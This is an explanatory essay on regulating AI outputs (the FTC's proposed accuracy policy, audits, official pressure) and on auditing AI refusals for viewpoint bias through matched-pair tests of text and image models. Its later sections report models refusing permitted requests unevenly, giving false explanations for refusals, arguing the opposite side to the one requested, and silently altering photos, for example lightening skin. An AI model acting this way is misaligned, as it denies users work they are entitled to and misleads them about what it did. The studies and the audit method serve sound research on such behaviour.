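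The government can probably require that the version of a model it runs on its own computers make a picture of a mother at a stove, but it probably can't blacklist a company because the public version won't. In practice this distinction may not protect the public version, because if maintaining two models is expensive, a provider may give everybody the one that satisfies its largest customer, and no court will find a violation in that decision.

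The administration's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell whether a government is acting on its needs as a buyer or punishing a company. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and, in a post, called it "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". He also complained in the post that Anthropic was trying to make the military obey its terms of service, which a customer may legitimately object to. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

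Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF contrast this with the treatment of xAI, which won a $200 million defence contract shortly after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic received an award of the same size under the same programme that summer, which weakens the comparison.

### The FTC's theory of deception

Consumer protection law, unlike government purchasing rules, applies to the photo editor on a private citizen's phone. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The Commission published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026 after a 2–0 vote.

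Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the Commission must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that affects the consumer's choices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out how the Commission gets from there to a model's politics:

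1. AI companies market their products as tools for solving problems, and so imply that the systems aim for the best output the technology allows.
2. Consumers therefore expect outputs that serve the objectives they stated, or would ordinarily have.
3. A company that secretly steers the system towards some other objective defeats this expectation, and may be deceiving them.

The Commission gives the example of a developer who trains a model to distort answers to factual questions, to make up for what the developer sees as "historical injustices". The developer's good motive would not be a defence. The Commission also suggests that Section 5 overrides state laws that require deception. It singles out Colorado's AI law, which it thinks could push companies to alter outputs for fear of liability for discrimination.

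A company can avoid all this by disclosing what it is doing. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company would have to make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those consumers "requested or would otherwise expect". A line buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The Commission excludes hallucinations, the false statements models produce through technical weakness, although a company could still get into trouble for misstating how often they occur.

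The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. The public had until 31 July to comment, and no final version seems to have followed. A final version would only state how the Commission reads the law. It would not bind companies as a statute does, and judges could disagree with it, but an investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court.

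### Objections to the proposal, and the Commission's defence

The most damaging criticism comes from Sayyed (2026), a lawyer, in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*. He agrees that AI companies get no exemption from Section 5 and that their motives don't matter, but he objects to nearly every other step in the Commission's argument. He argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are what the Commission has long called puffery, boasts that nobody takes literally. The Commission also cites a report that people accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time. Sayyed notes that this may show that people rely on the outputs, but it doesn't show what they believe about the model's training. He also objects that the Commission's only evidence that companies are secretly distorting facts is one news story about an Anthropic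 employee's remarks.

The Commission turned down a similar case in 2004, when campaigners asked it to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Its Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, refused because there was no way to judge the slogan without judging the news. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) adds that a 1922 encyclopedia promised freedom from political and religious bias "of any kind", far more than any AI company promises today. It concludes that the Commission can't police claims of objectivity without policing objectivity itself.

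Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also argue that there is no neutral version of a model to restore, because developers can't train a useful model without making choices of their own. The groups note that Grok's maker advertises "unfiltered answers" while Anthropic promises that Claude is "safe, accurate, and secure", so consumers already have some reason to expect the models to behave differently.

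Fentonmiller (2026) complains in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, on the technology blog Techdirt, that the FTC doesn't identify "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) predicts that the Commission will mostly ignore the comments it asked for.

In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer share the administration's dislike of state AI laws, calling the growing patchwork a real burden on interstate commerce, but they oppose "algorithmic speech policing" by a federal agency. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* treats removing bias as a way to make a system more accurate, whereas the FTC sees it as a source of distortion.

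The Commission presents its proposal as ordinary consumer protection. The FTC (2026) argues that a company that steers outputs towards a hidden ideological goal may contradict what it told customers about the product. Arnold & Porter expect the Commission to answer the free-speech objection by saying that the proposal targets misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and leaves editorial judgment alone. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, supports the proposal, calling it "an important step" in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), and wants the Commission to add a duty to label answers that rely on hostile governments' media.

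The defence works for specific promises. Suppose a provider advertised that it would write an equally good essay for either side of any moral question, but told its model to do a poor job for one side. A court could compare the instructions with the advertisement without deciding which side is right. Szóka and colleagues are therefore a little too sweeping. But the Commission's theory doesn't require such a specific promise. The Commission infers a single promise for the whole industry from assorted slogans, and then has to decide for itself which objectives count as ideological.

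### Whether an open refusal can deceive anyone

Most of this debate concerns answers to factual questions. Accuracy is a poor standard for edits, since a photograph edited to lengthen a stranger's skirt is deliberately inaccurate. The other half of the Commission's test, whether the system served the user's objective, fits edits better. Sayyed would limit the theory to things people can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, which would cover an edit request like "Remove the tattoos and change nothing else."

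Refusals also frustrate the user's objective. In a footnote, the Commission exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, because reasonable consumers would not expect such content (quoted in ACLU 2026). Sayyed replies that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from her goal in the same formal sense as a hidden commitment to equity, so both should require disclosure or neither should. The exemption would in any case cover few of the disputed edits. For example, a drawing that praises long skirts is almost certainly protected speech, as is one with the opposite message.

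A better reason to treat refusals differently is that the user can see them. If the woman who asks for a headscarf in her own photograph is refused and told which rule applies, she knows that she hasn't got her picture and roughly why. If the model instead adds a scarf pushed back to show her hair, without explanation, she may not notice that someone else's preference has replaced hers. Gemini's historical pictures contained unannounced changes like this, and a deliberately weak essay would be another example.

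An open refusal could still count towards deception in two situations. A company might sell a subscription by promising edits that it has already decided to block, in which case the advertisement is deceptive and the refusal helps to prove it. Or the refusal could give a false reason, such as blaming a technical fault for a decision about content. The Commission aims its theory at deliberate steering. The Adobe prompts that failed over words that appear nowhere in the guidelines look like mistakes instead, though the customers affected might feel deceived.

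The proposal would therefore do little for a user who wants neutrality. A church design company that announces its views on modesty could keep refusing every picture that conflicts with those views. A general-purpose provider with a moral-message rule could do the same, as long as it disclosed the rule prominently. Companies worried about an investigation might prefer a flat refusal to partial help, because a refusal is easier to disclose.

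### Mandatory audits

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of a broad AI bill for reactions. The bill, which has not become law, would require independent audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. In AI legislation, "high-risk" usually refers to systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans or housing, so the requirement might not cover an ordinary photo editor.

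New York City already requires audits of automated tools used in employment decisions. The ACLU cites this law and argues that such laws raise no First Amendment problem because they regulate conduct. An auditor of a hiring tool can count how many men and women it recommends, and could similarly count how many registered Republicans a lender's software turns down.

Viewpoint is much harder to audit because there is no agreed list of viewpoints to count. The auditor has to choose which requests to compare, and that choice can determine the result, as the trademark cases showed. The auditor must also decide whether two requests are alike, and people will disagree about whether an essay denying climate change is the counterpart of one affirming it, since some will object that one of them is false.

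The independent auditor would make these judgments initially, but would need a standard to apply. If a federal agency writes that standard or decides which audits are good enough, the president's appointees are indirectly judging neutrality. If the companies choose both the auditor and the standard, the audit may prove very little.

The First Amendment is a further obstacle. The ACLU points to a 2024 ruling in which a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made platforms report their policies on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think it is legally safer for government to ask for facts that already exist. They suggest publishing system prompts, the standing instructions a provider gives its model, and cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about these prompts. They consider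 benchmarks too unreliable to require for now.

Publishing a system prompt would expose an instruction to refuse pictures of traditional families, but not a refusal learned in training, which may be more common.

### Letters and threats

Officials can sometimes put pressure on companies without a new law. In 2018, after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, who regulated New York's insurers and banks, urged them to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association. The NRA sued, alleging that she had also privately told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the lawsuit to proceed. Under the ruling, officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not threaten a private company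 with punishment to make it suppress speech for them.

Courts look at the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The Court relied on a 1963 case in which a Rhode Island commission had sent booksellers lists of objectionable publications. The commission could not ban anything, but police tended to visit the booksellers afterwards.

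In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots. Somebody had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and some had put Trump last. Bailey suggested that such answers might be consumer fraud under Missouri law and demanded internal documents. Microsoft received a letter even though its Copilot had apparently declined to give any ranking.

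This resembles *Vullo* in the ways that matter. Bailey could sue the companies, he mentioned the law he might use, and he objected to an opinion about a politician. If he demands documents even when a provider refuses to rank presidents, no provider could satisfy him by being neutral. But he complained publicly, and the recipient of a letter asking for information can still fight it in court.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF fear that the FTC's vague standard would invite more pressure of this kind. They say such pressure worked in 2025, when the Commission asked the public for complaints about censorship by platforms and Meta loosened its rules on slurs. But Meta announced its main changes in January, before the Commission opened its inquiry in February, so the inquiry can't have caused them. Meta may still have been anticipating the new administration's wishes.

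*Vullo* protects providers less than it seems to. A company that quietly changes its model to please an official has little reason to sue, and users who can no longer make certain edits may never find out why. The NRA did sue, and a federal appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### Who decides what is slanted

A government that enforces neutrality has to decide which outputs are slanted, and it is often a party to the dispute. A provider might allow a heroic edit of the president's photograph but refuse one that adds a clown's nose, or the reverse. Under any of these schemes, the complaint could end up with an official whom that president can dismiss. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF give the example of vaccines. The World Health Organization's experts have concluded that vaccines don't cause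 autism, while the US government's own health agency now says that this conclusion is not based on evidence. A regulator of "accuracy" would have to choose between the two positions. The groups add that a later administration could use the same power against models whose treatment of climate science or American history it disliked.

Supporters of intervention reply that private power also threatens free expression. The White House's policy framework for AI, which the Commission cites, states that AI should not "silence or censor lawful expression or dissent". This is a serious point, made by people of very different politics. When a handful of companies decide what hundreds of millions of people can make, a user whose request is refused has no vote and often no appeal. The First Amendment does restrict only government, but that is little comfort to the user.

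A federal agency's mistake would spread further than a single provider's. If one provider wrongly refuses pictures of mothers at stoves, its competitors can still make them. But if an agency wrongly decides that such pictures are slanted, or that refusing them is, every large provider has to adjust at once, and users lose the variety that made any single refusal tolerable. This argument is weaker if the providers already refuse the same things. Even then, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the government to use competition law, which can give users more providers without judging what any of them produces.

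Government could also hold providers to promises they make voluntarily. A company's public commitment to make both sisters' pictures is specific enough that the FTC could enforce it under current law. But because such promises are enforceable, a provider's lawyers may advise it to make none.

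## Measuring whether refusals favour a viewpoint

Anyone with an account can test whether a provider treats the two sisters' pictures alike. Asking once for each picture proves little, because a model may refuse a request today and carry it out tomorrow. A proper audit involves sending many such pairs of requests, several times each, and comparing how often the model refuses each side. Researchers have run a fair number of audits on text but very few on edited photographs.

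### How a matched-pair audit works

The auditor first writes the pairs. One good pair can show that a written rule is slanted, but auditing a model takes dozens, because a filter may react to a single word unrelated to the viewpoint. Some researchers have a language model write the second half of each pair. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the model had to adapt a text about one group to another group while preserving its "core meaning, purpose, and intent".

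The auditor then sends every request several times, each time in a new conversation with the same settings, and classifies the replies. The auditor needs a written definition of refusal because replies that contain only weak arguments for the requested side, or arguments for the opposing side, are harder to classify than "I can't help with that". At least two people should independently label a sample of the replies to check any software that labels the rest.

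The last step is to compare the rates. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an auditor requests 200 essays against eating meat and 200 in favour. The model refuses 28 of the first group (14%) and 68 of the second (34%), a gap of 20 percentage points. If all the requests are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.14 × 0.86/200 + 0.34 × 0.66/200) ≈ 0.042

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, from roughly 12 to 28 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

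But repeats of one prompt are not independent. If the 200 requests on each side are 40 prompts sent five times each, and the model always answers a given prompt the same way, the repeats add no information. The usual correction treats n requests, with m repeats of each prompt, as about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent requests, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt.

| Correlation between repeats (ρ) | Independent requests per side | 95% interval for the gap |
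|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 12 to 28 points |
| 0.5 | 67 | 6 to 34 points |
| 1 | 40 | 2 to 38 points |

Running the same prompt several times shows how much a model's responses vary, but an auditor who wants a narrower confidence interval mostly needs more prompts. Calculating the difference in refusal rates within each pair of prompts, then averaging across pairs, can also help because the two prompts in a pair share a topic.

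### Unequal refusals and unequal harm

A gap too large for chance proves bias only if the two requests in each pair are equally harmful. Suppose an auditor uploads photographs of a woman who has agreed to the test, and the model refuses to shorten her skirt more often than it refuses to lengthen it. The refusals may reflect a bias towards modesty, or a filter may be reacting to bare skin. To find out which, the auditor could leave the skirt unchanged and ask the model only to add a caption praising either long skirts or short skirts. If the gap disappears, the amount of skin probably explained it.

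When the message itself causes the harm, as with the burning cross in *R.A.V.*, the auditor can ask people from both sides of the dispute to rate beforehand how harmful each request is, and drop any pair whose two requests get different ratings. The ratings are still judgements, but readers can at least see who made them.

An audit should report refusal rates for each topic separately, because opposite biases can cancel out in the total. For example, a model that refuses conservative requests about gender and progressive requests about religion might refuse both sides equally often overall.

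### The Oversight Board's study of political criticism

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (Oversight Board, July 2026) reports the uneven effect that Suzor described. In March, the Board's researchers sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. Two kinds asked for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. The targets came from ten jurisdictions. Five of these punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

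The researchers used four targets for each jurisdiction: a named leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole. They sent every request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia. They used the models' APIs and turned off the cloud companies' extra filters. Software classified the 13,524 replies, counting a flattering or neutral poem as a refusal. Its classifications matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

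On average, the models refused 14% of requests to criticise authorities in the permissive jurisdictions and 34% in the restrictive ones. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, puts the figure for China at 45%. The rates differed greatly between models. The table shows the eight models for which the Board's text gives both rates.

| Model | Company | Refusals, permissive | Refusals, restrictive |
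|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI (now SpaceXSI) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 refused a fair number of requests but did so evenly across viewpoints, while Gemini 3 Pro refused fewer but very unevenly. Google's two models also behaved quite differently from each other, so a company's published policy is a poor guide to what any one of its models will do.

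Grok 4 Fast treated jurisdictions less evenly when asked for satire or arguments endorsing violence against the authorities. It refused 89% of these requests for restrictive jurisdictions and 61% for permissive ones. It was the only model with a meaningful gap on these requests.

The models often explained their refusals with rules they didn't apply evenly. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president and wrote in one reply that this "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers against Xi Jinping, citing a general policy of not attacking world leaders, but produced every flyer against Trump. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations don't reliably show why a model refused, and a user who reads one has no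 way of knowing that it may be wrong.

After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board found that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95% interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The interval is wide despite the thousands of replies, partly because the comparison includes only five jurisdictions of each kind.

The Board says it can't determine the cause. The pattern might come from the models' training data, later training, deliberate restrictions, or a combination of these. The researchers used few prompts, did not test the companies' own chatbot apps, and did not vary the user's language or location. Taiwan also complicates any explanation based on local law, because it is a free country but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other permissive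 places. Sensitivity about China would explain this better than Taiwanese law.

The Board worries that people in Brisbane might not get help with a protest against China or Saudi Arabia, but its flyer request placed the protest inside the country being criticised. A request about Thailand, for example, could reasonably be taken to come from someone there, who might be jailed for the flyer, so the two sides of the comparison were not equally dangerous. Most of the models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits the explanation that the danger led to refusals. Even so, a warning would have respected the user's choice better than a refusal.

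The researchers also changed the target of the criticism but never asked for praise, so the study doesn't show whether a model that refused a flyer criticising the Thai king would also refuse one supporting him. A model that refused both would be avoiding the subject rather than taking his side. The study is strong evidence that several models treat similar requests unequally, but weaker evidence that they favour a viewpoint.

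### Unannounced changes and unreliable rules

An audit describes a model only at the time of the test. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each one. They also ran the articles through OpenAI's separate moderation filter. Average refusal rates were low, from 1.2% to 3.9%, but encyclopedia articles are among the mildest texts one could ask a model to reproduce.

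GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion, at about the time Texas legislators passed a bill against sending the drugs by post. The timing doesn't show that the bill caused the change. The figures show which subjects a model avoids, but the researchers never compared articles with opposing views, so the figures don't show whether it avoids particular opinions.

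Dai and colleagues also had reason to doubt the explanations for refusals. In the first run, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for 103 of its 166 refusals. But it had repeated longer articles, and it still refused some long articles after the researchers shortened them.

Image generators can change just as abruptly. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent the same 400 prompts about American politicians to three companies every week for 18 weeks. Stability AI blocked almost none of them until late October, when it began blocking about 64%. It relaxed again two weeks after the election. OpenAI usually blocked between 15% and 20%. When it blocked one wording of a prompt, it blocked a close paraphrase only a quarter of the time. It also rewrote prompts to remove the politicians'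 names, so many of the pictures it produced didn't show the person requested.

Refusals need to be tested directly, because a model's description of its own rules may not match its behaviour. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their policies on 45 categories of harmful request, then sent them such requests. A score of 1 meant that a model's behaviour always matched its description. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.80, GPT-4.1 0.55, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.29 and Llama 3.3 0.25, although o4-mini gave no usable description for 13 of the categories. DeepSeek's stated policy was to refuse every request for religious proselytising, but its behaviour never matched that policy. All four models described the same type of rule in only five categories (11%).

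The exact scores deserve some caution for two reasons. First, most of the test prompts were reworded versions of the originals, and models refuse the reworded versions far less often. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals and 23% of the reworded prompts. Second, Mittal describes DeepSeek-V3.1, which judged the policies, as external to the four models tested, but it was one of them. Neither problem makes a model's description of itself reliable evidence of its behaviour. The providers' published rules may not be much better. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio et al., 2024) found that image generators' actual behaviour differed from their official safety guidelines.

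### From refusing a side to arguing the other one

Early tests of chatbots found many outright refusals. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, The Future of Free Speech added when it published its first results in February 2024 that chatbots would generally write for one side of an argument but not the other. The group called this evidence anecdotal. One example was a refusal to write Facebook posts against transgender women competing in women's sports.

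The same year, Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra published *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, which tested GPT-3.5 by giving it the same requests from invented users with different short biographies. The model refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user was young, female or Asian-American. It also tended to refuse to argue for political positions that the user would probably reject. Even support for a particular American football team affected the refusal rate. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the method remains useful for detecting discrimination based on who the user is rather than what the message says.

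*That Violates My Policies*, a 2025 Future of Free Speech report led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, says that some models had become more open by April 2025. For the report, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton ran a larger test. They generated 264 questions from 50 news headlines, then asked four models to answer each question both "yes" and "no" and to write a social media post for each side. The models refused none of the 4,224 requests.

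Some of the posts nevertheless argued the opposite of what the researchers had requested.

| Model | Asked to argue "yes", argued "no" | Asked to argue "no", argued "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 22% |

The researchers asked GPT-4o for a post saying that suspending a professor over comments on Gaza would not infringe academic freedom, but it wrote one defending academic freedom. They asked DeepSeek to accuse China of destabilising the Middle East, and it wrote that China promotes peace. A count of refusals would have missed both cases, because neither model refused to write.

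The table doesn't show that GPT-4o leans left or right, because "yes" was the conservative answer to some questions and the progressive answer to others. Some of the reversals, such as those on whether event organisers should put safety first, weren't about politics. GPT-4o also did the classifying, and was 89% accurate when people checked it, so the figures of 2% and 3% could be mostly labelling errors. Such errors are less likely to explain the 22%. The direct answers matched the requested side more than 90% of the time, much more often than the posts did. The Future of Free Speech suggests that models may be more sensitive to requests for material meant to reach a wider public.

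A model can return text that supports the opposite side from the one requested without refusing, so an audit of edits has to examine the edited text, including the strength of its arguments.

### Evidence on edited photographs

In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) came closest to a matched audit of photo editing. They asked one OpenAI model and one Google model to edit each of 1,002 AI-generated faces in eight ways, making the person look Hispanic, Asian, black or white, and either gay or straight. If a model refused, they tried again, up to five attempts in all.

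Google's model refused almost nothing. OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30% of the edits, depending on the collection of faces. It refused requests for "gay" more often than "straight", and for Asian and Hispanic more often than black and white. Repeating an identical request sometimes changed its answer. A smaller check with 100 photographs of real people found similar refusal rates, 21% for OpenAI and 3% for Google. The main tests ran in December 2025 and early January 2026, nine months after Joanne Jang listed refusing to make somebody's eyes "look more Asian" among OpenAI's past mistakes.

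The gap in refusal rates between "gay" and "straight" edits is hard to interpret. A bully might use the "gay" edit to mock a classmate, and in some countries it could put a man in danger, while the "straight" edit would rarely hurt anyone. The model may have refused because the edit could harm gay people, or because it classed the word "gay" as offensive, which is the implication Jang wanted to avoid. Datta and colleagues are more troubled by the edits that went through, so an even refusal rate would not have satisfied them. Software could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy, which suggests that the models relied on stereotypes.

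Their experiments also show that an audit's result can depend heavily on how the requests are worded. They asked OpenAI's model to make people look as if they had a criminal record, or as if they had none. When the request also specified a black person, the model refused 79% of the "criminal record" edits and 17% of the "no criminal record" edits. When the researchers added an instruction not to include placards or turn the picture into a police photograph, both companies' models carried out more than 97% of the requests.

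Image-editing models can also fail without refusing. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) had three downloadable models each apply 20 instructions to 84 portraits, producing 5,040 pictures. The models sometimes returned the portrait almost unchanged, for example when asked to show the person as a wheelchair user. The researchers call this "soft erasure". The models also made unrequested changes. According to two AI judges, skin became lighter in 72% to 75% of the edits of Indian and black people and 44% of the edits of white people.

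Human raters saw less skin lightening than the AI judges did, but they confirmed that it differed by race. They also judged fewer of the requested edits successful, so the AI judges probably missed some silent failures. Because they used only 12 portraits for each racial group, Seo and colleagues don't treat their percentages as estimates for the general population. Even so, when someone asks to see himself as a chief executive and gets a paler version of himself, the picture reflects the model's association of that job with lighter skin.

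Studies of pictures generated from text add some indirect evidence:

- **Race and religion.** In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 44% of prompts about race and 30% of those about religion, including neutral ones. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed on only 0.3% of all prompts.
- **Politics.** *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political prompts in Chinese about China and 66% of those about Taiwan, but under 17% of those for English-speaking countries. The language changed along with the country, so either could be responsible.

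Google's model was the permissive one in the editing test and the strict one in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. The two tests used different versions of the model and different prompts, but the reversal is a good reason not to predict how a provider handles edits from how it handles generation. Models that describe photographs can also refuse unevenly. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL declined to describe 51% of Asian people and 35% of black people, although four of the six models tested hardly ever refused.

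### The missing study

No published audit seems to have sent commercial photo editors matched requests about dress, religion or political symbols. Existing studies of editing cover race, sexual orientation, occupation and disability, and mostly test for stereotyping. Nobody has measured whether a provider would refuse DignifAI's edit more or less often than its opposite.

Such a study would need photographs of adults who had agreed to every edit, and pairs like these:

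| Change | One request | Its counterpart | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dress | Lengthen the skirt from the knee to the ankle | Shorten it from the ankle to the knee | The two lengths shown |
| Religion | Add a headscarf | Remove a headscarf | The person and the setting |
| Political symbol | Add a badge supporting abortion rights | Add a badge opposing them | The size and style of the badge |
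| Weight | Make the person heavier | Make the person thinner | The degree of change |
| Message | A caption saying a mother belongs at home | A caption saying she belongs at work | The picture itself |

Researchers would write each request in several ways and send it to every large provider through both the app and the API, which may have different filters. They would record refusals, ignored instructions and unrequested changes separately. People who didn't know the purpose of the study would judge whether each edit had succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 14% and 24%, the researchers would need about 240 independent requests on each side of each dispute. Repeating 48 prompts five times would not be enough, because the repeats would not be independent.

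Testers should also run each pair of requests a second time, stating that the photograph shows a stranger who hasn't agreed. Under a harm-only rule, refusals should then rise sharply and about equally for both sides. A provider that refused only one side's requests would be judging their message.

Outsiders could do all of this with ordinary accounts, but only the providers' staff could check the logs to see which stage had produced a refusal. If a filter had reacted to the word "lace", staff could then correct the filter without rewriting the policy.
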